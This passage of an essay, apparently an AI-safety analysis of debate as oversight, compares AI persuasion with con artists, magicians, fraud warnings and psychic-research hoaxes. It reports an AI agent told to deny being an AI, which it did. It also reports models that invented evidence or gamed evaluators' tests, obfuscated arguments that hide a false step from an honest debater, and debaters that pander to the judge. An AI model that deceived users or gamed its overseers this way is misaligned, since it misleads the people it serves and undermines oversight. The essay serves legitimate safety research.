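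A change of mind that fades within months can still matter if someone has to decide soon after the conversation. The mark in a short con has to stay persuaded for only a few minutes, and so does a judge who gives a verdict straight after a debate.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants had chosen to take part and were talking to strangers. People may respond differently to someone they know and trust, and experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than debaters. The results might also differ in speech or face to face, or with more at stake than £1. Some rules also limited the human side. Debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers, and they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied.

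### A week with a stranger

Fraudsters have much longer than 14 minutes to work on a victim. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on romance-baiting scripts, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

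The researchers had to make the agent less machine-like. It broke up long replies, added small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. It could restart conversations that had gone quiet, and it had instructions to deny being an AI. One participant grew suspicious because the agent was so kind, asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its denial.

Of the 22 people in the final analysis, ten (46%) installed the app for the AI and four (18%) did so for the human partner. With so few participants, the true rates could plausibly be from about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partner.

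Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, then six agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. A split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the two were equally persuasive. If nobody said yes to both, then ten agreed only to the AI's request and four only to the human's, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that the AI was better at getting people to comply, but not a good estimate of how much better.

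The difference in trust is better supported. People rated their trust in both partners on several scales, and the AI's higher overall score would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). But the results may not apply to other people or other scammers. Most participants came from a university community, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training and lacked trafficked workers' months of practice and fear of punishment. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over one's savings.

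### More labour or new exploits?

An AI system could beat a skilled person by doing more of what people already do, or by finding an exploit that people have missed. In the debating experiments, the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from doing more work. It could recall and type more than any debater, and at human speed it only tied with them. A useful further test would give the debaters a research team and a stock of prepared answers.

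Labour may also explain much of the result in the week-long study. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it a very good listener. A human operator who gave one person that much attention might win similar trust, but few scam compounds could spare the staff for this.

The automated searches mostly found methods that con artists would recognise. The adversary in the trust game paid out early and cheated later. The models trained on approval invented evidence, as dishonest advocates do. The programs that passed the evaluators' tests were tailored to how those evaluators worked, much as Furey's gang had packed the wallet for the check that Norfleet would make. The searches that improved on human practice did so mainly through better timing and by fitting the method more closely to the target. Few con artists could predict someone's next choice well enough to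 place a reward exactly where that person would miss it.

The altered images are the best candidate for a new kind of exploit, since nobody could work out by hand which tiny changes to make. But they affect people only weakly.

These studies are weak evidence about whether stronger exploits exist, because few of them included a search for new ones. In the debating experiments, researchers gave the AI a known strategy and didn't train it on which conversations changed people's minds. Dezfouli and colleagues did run a search, but their games allowed so few moves that there was little to discover besides timing. A better test would be to train an AI persuader on real people's verdicts, limit its replies to human speed and length, and see whether it still beat the human debaters.

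## Does human trickery set a lower bound on what a stronger optimizer could do?

A program that could do everything a good con artist does would mislead people at least as often as the con artist. In that sense, human trickery obviously sets a lower bound, a level that the true figure can't fall below. People who worry about AI debaters usually have a stronger claim in mind, that the true figure is well above the bound. The argument for it has five premises:

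1. Skilled humans reliably mislead competent adults.
2. They found their methods by weak search, with few trials and poor feedback.
3. Such a weak search has probably not exhausted what works.
4. A stronger optimizer can search further, because it has better feedback and better models of its targets.
5. What it finds will also work on a judge who is alert and wants to get the answer right.

If all five premises are true, a judge can go further wrong than human tricks show. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 33% sure of all five. The conclusion could still be true if one of them were false, but it would need other support.

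### What tricksters control

A magician controls what the audience can see, and a con artist can pick the mark. Without such advantages, a good method may do badly, as the French Drop did with Cole and Millett's online viewers.

But some cons work on people whom nobody picked for being gullible, such as the jeweller and the barmen in *The Real Hustle*. A narrower form of the premise seems safe: skilled people can mislead many competent adults, and sometimes nearly all of them, if they control the evidence and the adults can't easily check it.

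A judge can ask questions, which a theatre audience can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could interact with the debaters between turns. But a judge who knows little about the subject gets nearly all the evidence from the debaters, much as Norfleet got his from Furey's gang, and this dependence grows as the questions get harder.

### Centuries of practice

A single magician learns slowly, but magicians have borrowed from each other for centuries. As a rough guess, suppose that 10,000 magicians have each given 100 shows a year for 150 years. That makes 150 million shows in which to test tricks. A service that holds a million conversations a day would reach that number in five months. The magicians also lost most of what they could have learned, since few recorded how often a trick failed.

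Evolution may have been improving human persuasion for as long as people have lived in groups, since those who could talk others round probably had an advantage. Our ancestors had no similar need for algebra. Human brains might therefore be close to the best possible design for persuasion but far from it for mathematics. The same history would also have made people good at resisting persuasion.

But that resistance evolved against people speaking face to face, whom listeners usually knew or could ask about. *Book Review*, an essay on the website Traditions of Conflict, points out that humans didn't evolve among frequent messages from competing strangers. It also argues that wariness has led deceivers to put on more elaborate performances, citing the anthropologist Manvir Singh's account of shamans, who compete to convince observers that they can influence events nobody controls.

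Some weaknesses also survived evolution because they rarely mattered. Missing the kind of change that the princess card trick depends on probably harmed few of our ancestors.

So the human search for tricks was stronger than one magician's career would suggest, but it covered live performance and conversation far more thoroughly than long technical arguments in writing. Lawyers have tested arguments on juries for centuries, but they seldom learn exactly what decided a verdict.

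### Is the best persuader so far near the limit?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could be much better at creating a cult than the best cult leaders in history. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but nostalgebraist was sceptical of a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people with no inclination to join a cult.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof should be on anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value yet observed. Absolute zero is far colder than an Athenian winter, though Socrates might have supposed that nothing could be. Scientists accept absolute zero as a limit because experiments and theory support it. Alexander knew of no comparable reason to think that the best manipulator so far had reached the limit of manipulation.

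Alexander also thought Hubbard was a poor example of the extreme, because people stop calling a movement a cult once it grows large enough. He gave the example of Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and was dictator of Germany little more than a decade later. His next example was Muhammad, whom he described as a genius at building movements, not as a manipulator.

The point about temperature is a good reason not to assume a limit, but it isn't evidence that any limit is far away. The historical examples are weaker. Many ambitious people with skills similar to Hitler's got nowhere, so his success partly reflects luck and the crisis in Germany. He also had followers, newspapers and eventually a police force to help him. We can't infer from any of this how often one speaker could mislead one attentive judge.

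How much a stronger optimizer could improve on human tricks also depends on whether the limit comes from the persuader or the target. The criss-cross force already fools almost everyone, so no optimizer could do much better. Derren Brown's words and gestures led only 18% of people to name the three of diamonds, which leaves more room for improvement, but a better performer could raise that figure only if people's choice of card can be influenced further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) mentions influential theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

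An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues bears directly on Alexander's point. After allowing for chance, human persuaders of the same kind differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The AI did clearly better than the best individual, though someone who had seen only the human results could easily have assumed that person's score was near the limit. The experiment shows that the best human wasn't at the limit, but it doesn't reveal a new kind of trick, since the AI apparently did better by supplying more information.

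Much of what human tricksters have missed may also be small, ordinary improvements. Suppose that ten changes to a trick each raise the odds of success by a tenth. One change would raise a 50% success rate to about 52%, and all ten would raise it to 72% if their effects combine. A magician who tries the trick on 20 people a week would need about 13 years to confirm one of these changes, while the service could test all ten in an afternoon.

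### Feedback from people

Chess players also had centuries of shared practice, and much clearer feedback than magicians, but programs still overtook them. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, says that the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

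Persuasion is harder for a program to practise than chess. A chess program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time. A program learning to persuade people has no such substitute for a person, and it is hard to tell whether someone has really changed their mind. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned records of people persuading each other into training environments, where reinforcement learning made even small models much more persuasive. So a program can practise persuasion, but its gains in an artificial environment may come from quirks that real people don't share.

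Some real settings give good feedback. A company that earns commission through a chatbot learns which conversations led to a sale. A debate gives even better feedback because it produces a clear winner within minutes, so debaters trained on human verdicts could learn much faster than con artists do.

The evidence that AI can use better models of its targets is mixed. Programs have steered people in simple games by predicting their choices. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion* predicts that near-future gains will come less from personalisation or larger AI models than from training and prompting that help AI use information. AI's lead over elite debaters seems to have come from quantity, so it is unclear whether a stronger optimizer can find something that people have missed.

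The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance in many areas is already close to the limit, because some error is unavoidable.

AI has caught up with skilled human forecasters but has not clearly pulled ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI agents have also matched skilled forecasters on another test, ForecastBench. These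 results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up and then stall, and the next few years of results should show whether it does.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that experiments are already refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, and cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about them. But people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a study, and the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that earlier tests asked people to give up at most a £20 bonus to charity. The essay also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These harms are serious, but they involve only a few of a huge number of users, so they are weak evidence about the average adult.

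Self-interest protects a judge less than it protects an investor, because a judge usually loses little from a wrong verdict. Even a judge who would lose money by being wrong can't tell which verdict is wrong.

Something similar applies to the gap between experiments and ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world, partly because an AI can't make people listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't outperform professionals outside the laboratory, but finds this surprisingly hard to establish, especially since persuasion includes building relationships and directing attention as well as arguing. In a debate, the judge has agreed to read both sides carefully, so the debater already has the attention that advertisers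 and campaigners must compete for.

### People on their guard

Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are much less gullible than most psychologists suppose. He says they have mechanisms of "open vigilance", which check what others say against cues such as whether the speaker has earned trust. These mechanisms keep out most harmful beliefs but let people change their minds when they get good evidence. In Mercier's view, nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

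*Book Review* retells how a respectable-looking man conned Mercier out of twenty euros by saying he was a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. The man's business card was fake. Mercier explains that he had accepted the man's claim to be a doctor, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to their face. He compares the man to Samuel Thompson, who around 1850 greeted strangers in New York and Philadelphia as old acquaintances and asked if they trusted him with their watch. Some handed it over because refusing would have been embarrassing.

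A judge wouldn't feel that embarrassment, because their job is to reject one of the two sides. But Mercier says that changing someone's mind takes long-established trust, clear expertise and sound arguments, and an AI system could acquire the first two honestly. A system earns some trust by giving a judge hundreds of correct answers that the judge can check. Those answers work like a convincer if the system later misleads the judge on a question they can't check.

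*Book Review* accepts that people aren't naturally gullible, but points out that they easily believe claims that fit what they already think. Irving and colleagues similarly worried that a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge believes, and that the honest side's reply might then depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

People may also be less vigilant with an AI than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they thought was either a person or a chatbot. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had said that AI was hard to persuade,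 often because they thought its opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in trying. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they might defend a more important belief harder. But the finding suggests that a judge shouldn't rely on their own instinct to object.

### An experiment in resisting persuasion

In 2025, the writer of a newsletter for Manifold, a play-money prediction market, opened a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". The writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and would have put the chance of succeeding at about 80%. A couple of hundred people traded, which meant many of them stood to gain from changing the writer's mind or keeping it the same.

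Users threatened bad ratings, offered cat pictures and promised to eat a lot of meat if the answer was no. One trader, who had a side bet with his son about the result, sent long messages every day, alternately hostile and friendly, but was pleasant in person. On the last day, several people pledged large donations to charity, bringing the total to about $4,000. The writer settled the market as "yes".

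The writer concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. That happened for much of the month, but the writer still gave in. It also happened only because people on the other side had something at stake and could see what was going on. Con artists try to keep such people away, which is why Spencer went home with Norfleet. Pressure can also build on itself, as when one friend urges someone to drink and the rest of the table joins in.

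The users honoured the large pledges, so the donations weren't a trick. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks most persuasion is honest. The persuader finds an action that benefits both sides and shows the other person why it is good for them. Binder expects AI to become superhuman at this, and argues that this skill sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, even without manipulation.

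Binder's bound shows that a judge could understand a question perfectly and still give the wrong verdict in return for something they value more. It doesn't measure how easily an AI could deceive a judge. In the experiment, someone who was alert and publicly committed to one answer still changed it. This was one person, and a critic thought the price was low, so the result can't establish how many people would accept such an offer.

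### Knowing that it is a trick

Suppose a magician places six cups upside down on a table, slips a coin under one, and slides them around. He offers a spectator £100 if she can find the coin. She knows this is a trick, and nothing he does will make her think the coin has melted through the table. She also doubts that it is under the cup where it seems to be. If she is right, she can rule out that cup. She isn't fooled, but she has only a one-in-five chance of finding the coin under the remaining cups.

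With two cups, she could use her doubt to find the coin, as long as the magician always moved it. If he sometimes left it in place, she would have to guess.

Ekroll and colleagues' viewers were in much the same position. They knew each trick had a secret, but few found it even after three viewings when it relied on a hidden part of an object.

A mark can escape a con through distrust alone. Norfleet could have kept his money by going home, without finding out who "Stetson" was or how the wallet got into the chair. But distrust isn't enough for a judge who has to choose between two debaters' answers. If she distrusts both debaters equally, she can only fall back on what she thought before the debate, and people want debates for questions that judges can't answer alone.

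A judge who is unsure can sometimes decline to answer, for example by refusing to let an AI system carry out a plan. This is safer than being fooled, but a judge who refuses often will also block many good plans. Refusing when unsure also helps a dishonest debater who wants a plan stopped, because they only need to confuse the judge.

### What an opposing expert has to do

Now suppose that a second magician is sitting beside the spectator, saw where the coin went, and tells her to lift the cup on the left. She doesn't need to trust him, because she can look. If he only says that the first magician palmed the coin, and the first magician denies it, she has to take one expert's word against another's. An opponent closes the gap by turning a question that the judge can't answer into one that she can. (For a similar reason, people investigating psychics have sometimes taken a magician with them.)

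Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of this with programs. The judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from four or six dots of its ink. In the debates, two programs took turns choosing the dots, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both could calculate how the judge would react, so both were strong optimizers against it. The table gives the share of pictures the judge identified correctly from random dots, and the share of debates the honest program won.

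| Dots | Random dots | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Having an opponent helped most when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Some magic tricks depend on avoiding such a commitment. For example, a spectator could ruin equivoque by making the magician say beforehand what touching an object will mean.

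The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random dots were fairly scattered. It was easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only ink, so the honest side couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. An opponent who knows the answer may therefore still lose if the rules exclude the one piece of evidence that would settle it.

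In an informal game, two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and a judge had to decide who was right. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They keep narrowing the dispute until a single pixel can settle it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play, but they hadn't yet tested this formally.

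They hoped debaters could narrow down much harder questions in the same way. In a proof of several thousand pages, one debater would name the first faulty step, and the two would argue about smaller and smaller parts of it until they reached an inference the judge could check.

That only works if the honest debater can find the fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides the false step so well that the honest debater can only guess where it is. Suppose an argument has 200 plausible steps, one of them is false, and the honest debater can challenge only one. Even if the honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong, a guess has only a 0.5% chance of picking the false step. An expert in this position is like a magician fooled by another magician.

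So a judge can't always assume that an unanswered argument is correct. The original proposal relied on something close to that rule, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* questions whether it would hold in practice. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate helped judges in those experiments when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is better evidence that debate needs a skilled opponent than that AI can't be one. In a later experiment, training models by having them debate themselves improved a judge's accuracy by only about 4%.

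The opposing debater also has to disagree. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona, even when it conflicted with their stated beliefs. Two such debaters might both tell a judge what the judge wanted to hear. Assigning them opposite sides would prevent this, but one might then have to argue against its own belief. The models were less persuasive when they did that, which helps the judge if their beliefs are correct. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs got higher ratings for quality, particularly clarity and relevance.

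## Warnings, training and experts in deception

When no honest expert is there to point out a trick, knowing exactly what to look for helps people spot it themselves. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an early misdirection experiment in which viewers who already knew how a trick worked noticed the method more often and directed their gaze closer to where it happened. Fraud victims rarely get such precise help. A warning may be weeks old by the time they need it, or describe a different scam.

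### Warnings

Scheibe and colleagues tested both problems in a 2014 field experiment on people who had already lost money to telemarketing fraud. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, elderly volunteers phoned these people and warned them about one of two types of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned them and a control group who had received no warning, and told them that they qualified for a government grant and that, for $279, a company would help them apply. The caller only asked them to accept a package containing an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number.

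Both warnings made people less likely to accept without hesitation. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, while a warning about the other scam protected people only partly, because more of them voiced doubts but still accepted. However, the same-scam warning worked only at two weeks, while the other still had some effect at four weeks. The FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group (2024), in *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research*, takes this as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than the details.

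Many people fall for scams they already know about. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known about the method, but 67.4% hadn't considered at the time that they might be dealing with a scam. This suggests that people can know about a scam without thinking of it at the right moment. It doesn't show that warnings are useless, because the survey leaves out anyone a warning saved.

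Daiku and colleagues tested this by inventing a "black background effect". In a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the experiment, they told some participants that white letters on black make readers gullible and that con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Some read it carefully, and others did sums at the same time. Among careful readers, the warning raised the advertiser's score for manipulation from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 7. Among people doing sums, it made almost no difference (4.4 without it, 4.5 with it). Yet 96% of those who had received the warning recognised it in a test afterwards. A fraudster may therefore be able to defeat a warning just by keeping the victim busy.

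The same experiment shows that a false warning can put people off a product for no good reason. The black background effect doesn't exist, so the colours of the advertisement were harmless. Careful readers who had received the warning were still less keen to buy the water, at 2.3 out of 7 compared with 3.3.

Victims often explain away a warning shown at the moment of payment, even though this timing should solve the memory problem. In *Mental States*, a study that included interviews with scam victims, 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid. Some skipped it, some took it for a general notice or a bug, and a few asked the scammer about it. The FTC's advisory group describes people who saw shop signs about gift card scams and ignored them because the scammer had told them to. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 30 people who received a single warning during a scripted scam were hardly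 more suspicious than 30 who received none, although a study that small could miss a useful effect.

Better-designed warnings help somewhat. The advisory group cites experiments in which people paid more attention to warnings that seemed to be about their own transaction, or that made them stop and choose before continuing.

### Telling fraud from honest offers

Suppose someone receives 1,000 offers, ten of them fraudulent. She accepts four of the frauds and turns down 100 of the honest offers. After a course on fraud, she accepts only two of the frauds. If she still turns down about 100 honest offers, she has become better at telling frauds from honest offers. If she now turns down 300, she may just have become more suspicious of everything, rejecting 200 more honest offers to avoid two more frauds.

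An experiment that presents people only with frauds can't distinguish between these outcomes. The mock phone scam had this limitation, since nobody received an honest call. A fair test has to count both how often people accept something false and how often they reject something true. Rejecting something true matters even more for someone judging a debate, where one of the two sides may well be right.

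Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, measured both. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video, read a text with the same content, or receive no lesson. The lesson described five techniques that fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns or creating urgency. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers based on real ones, and in a genuine offer from a large brokerage. Three months later, half of those who had taken the lesson received it again in the other format as a reminder. Six months after the start, everyone rated a larger set of offers. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely).

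| Group | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson, at the start | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Text, straight afterwards | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Video, straight afterwards | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| No lesson, six months later | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Lesson without reminder, six months later | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Lesson and reminder, six months later | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Without a lesson, people found the frauds slightly more attractive than the genuine offer. Immediately after a lesson, they clearly preferred the genuine offer. The lesson also made them a little more wary of the genuine offer, but most of the change came from better judgment.

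Without a reminder, the benefit was gone after six months. With one, about a quarter of the original effect remained, and people were no less willing to invest in the genuine offers. The results were similar for fraudulent offers they hadn't seen before. But even the group that got the reminder found the frauds more attractive than the genuine offers, and nobody was investing real money.

The lesson also did little for the people who might need it most, the third with the lowest scores on cognitive tests. The reminder had no detectable benefit for them. Six months later, those among them who had only read the text were less worried about losing money in the frauds than similar people who had received no lesson.

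Practice may work better than explanation. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study in which more than 1,000 people took one of four online courses on impostor scams. Only the course that exposed people to a watered-down scam worked. Real scams don't seem to have the same benefit for their victims. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* cites surveys in which past victims were more likely than other people to fall for another scam, perhaps because whatever made them vulnerable the first time hadn't changed.

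### Phishing training at work

A phishing email appears to come from a trusted sender so that people will click a link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. This method assumes that people learn best from a mistake they have just made.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. For eight months, each employee received one fake phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four training pages or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the groups assigned to training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

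The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy, a difference about 17 times the effect of the training. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Anyone who can keep sending messages will eventually catch many people who ignored the early ones.

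The training may have failed partly because employees rarely finished it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one and didn't finish, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's annual course was compulsory, but how recently someone had taken it made no detectable difference to whether they clicked.

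Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained staff at a financial technology company before sending them fake phishing emails. Some watched lectures, others also practised on examples, and a small control group had no training. Among 12,511 employees, neither kind of training had a reliable effect on how many clicked on or reported the emails. The click rate rose from 7% for emails that raters had judged easy to spot to 15% for hard ones. However, in 36% to 55% of the campaigns, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it, which could give a security team time to protect other employees.

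*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that training people after they click on a fake email does harm. The researchers analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this difference was because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

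The effect was largest when the next email used the same kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, so the lesson didn't carry over even to the most similar emails. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking without bad consequences emboldens people. Another possibility is that different people fall for different kinds of email, and some were twice sent the kind that works on them. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The pages that explained how emotions and mental shortcuts mislead people, and urged them to report suspicious emails, seemed to remove nearly all of the increase.

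These studies tested training as employers usually deliver it, so a motivated person with a good teacher might learn much more. They also recorded only how people responded to fake emails, not how many real ones they ignored. The vacation email worked because it looked like something a personnel department would send. An employee who avoided every message like it would miss real news about their vacation.

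### Magicians in the laboratory

Scientists who tested people claiming psychic powers were educated, suspicious of fraud and often able to design the tests themselves. Several were fooled anyway, and magicians helped find out how it happened.

In the early 1920s, *Scientific American* offered $2,500 to anyone who could produce physical psychic phenomena under test conditions. Its committee included the Harvard psychologist William McDougall, the physicist Daniel Comstock and the escape artist Harry Houdini. The strongest candidate was Mina Crandon, a Boston surgeon's wife known as Margery. Other investigators had attended many of her séances before Houdini first went in July 1924, and some were inclined to believe her.

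The séances took place in the dark, and the people on either side of Crandon held her hands and kept their feet against hers. A box on the floor contained an electric bell that rang when something pressed on the lid. Houdini said he had worn a tight bandage below his knee all day to make the skin tender, and that he felt her leg slide past his towards the box. At later sittings, he had her sit in a wooden cabinet with openings for her head and arms. Someone found a folding ruler inside it, and each side accused the other of putting it there. The magazine never paid the prize.

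Houdini knew to doubt the foot contact in the test. Anyone sitting beside Crandon could feel her foot, but he expected her to move it. He wasn't a neutral witness, though, since he was building a second career on exposing mediums. The quarrel over the ruler shows why a specialist's word isn't enough to settle a case.

In 1972 and 1973, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, laser physicists at the Stanford Research Institute, tested Uri Geller, an Israeli performer famous for bending spoons. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, they reported that Geller had copied hidden drawings while shut in a shielded room. They also reported that he had correctly named the top face of a die in a closed steel box all eight times he answered; he declined to answer on two other trials. They said they hadn't been able to test the metal bending under adequate controls.

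The psychologist Ray Hyman, who had worked as a magician, visited the institute in 1972 and thought Geller was using ordinary tricks. The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann later pointed out that the shielded room had a hole in the wall for cables. Nobody has shown that Geller used the hole, and he has maintained that his powers were real. But shielding against radio waves doesn't stop someone from looking through a hole or getting help from a friend outside.

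Geller did much worse when a magician helped to set the conditions. Before he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in 1973, the staff asked the magician James Randi for advice. They supplied their own props and didn't let Geller or his companions near the props until the show. The host, Johnny Carson, had once been a magician too. Geller tried for about 20 minutes without success and said he didn't feel strong. A single failure proves little about someone who says his powers come and go, which makes such a claim very hard to test.

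### Project Alpha

In 1979, Washington University in St. Louis received $500,000 for a psychic research laboratory led by the physicist Peter Phillips. Randi arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics. He told them to admit the truth at once if anyone asked whether they were using tricks, but by their account nobody asked.

Randi also wrote to Phillips with a list of 11 precautions and offered to help without pay. He advised the laboratory never to let a subject change the procedure during a test, and to put out only one permanently marked object at a time. Phillips did not accept the offer at first.

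In one early test, the researchers laid out several spoons they had already measured, each with a paper tag on a loop of string. The young men swapped some of the tags, so when the researchers measured the spoons again, the shapes no longer matched the records. The spoons seemed to have bent without anyone applying force. More accurate instruments would have made the result look even stronger, because the error was in the labels.

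In another test, the researchers left a subject alone with a picture in a stapled envelope. He took out the staples, looked at the picture and put the staples back through the same holes.

In 1981, the laboratory showed a film of its results at a meeting of parapsychologists, and Randi and others criticised the controls. Phillips then asked for Randi's advice and tightened the procedures, after which Shaw and Edwards could do very little. Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983, and the laboratory closed two years later. Most of the details come from Randi, who had set out to embarrass the field. In the laboratory's defence, the loosest tests were exploratory, and its staff acted on the criticism.

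### Two kinds of expertise

Physicists are trained to study objects that can't deceive them. A metal bar behaves the same whether or not the experimenter is watching, and an error in measuring it is as likely to favor one theory as another. Physicists therefore concentrate on measuring precisely. Shaw and Edwards interfered with steps that nobody thought of as part of the experiment, such as the handling of the tags, and left the measurements alone.

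Researchers may also have been too accommodating. If psychic powers are delicate, it seems reasonable to let subjects relax, choose the moment and try something else when a test isn't going well, but the same freedom lets a magician drop a trick that is about to fail.

Randi's good advice depended on knowing many methods and thinking about what each set of conditions would allow, not on special insight into human cognition. This kind of knowledge has limits. Houdini boasted that he could work out any card trick if he saw it three times. In 1922, a younger magician named Dai Vernon had Houdini initial a card, put it second from the top of the deck, and then showed that it had risen to the top. Vernon repeated the trick several times, and Houdini never explained it. In the 1970s, a few magicians who watched Geller also said they knew of no trickery that could account for what they saw.

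We can't estimate from such stories how often experts are fooled, since people retell the memorable cases. But the stories do show that when a magician says "I can't see how it's done", that is only weak evidence that there is no trick. The evidence would be even weaker if a machine had found the method through a search no magician had made.

Exposing psychics is also a one-sided test of skill. If nobody has psychic powers, an investigator who says "fraud" every time will never be wrong. Someone looking for deception in a debate would also encounter honest arguments, and there is little evidence on how often experts in deception would accuse the honest side.

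Following Randi's advice about conditions was more dependable than relying on anyone to catch a trick in progress. With only one permanently marked spoon on the table, Shaw and Edwards would have had no tags to swap, even if nobody had watched their hands.

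## Procedures and institutions that do not rely on spotting the trick

Some defences against fraud, like Randi's single marked spoon, work even when the target is completely fooled. They include checking a claim through a channel the deceiver doesn't control, making the victim wait, requiring more than one person to authorise a payment, and making someone other than the victim bear the loss. All of them still depend on people, and a stronger optimizer would look for those people.

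### Logins that fail on a fake site

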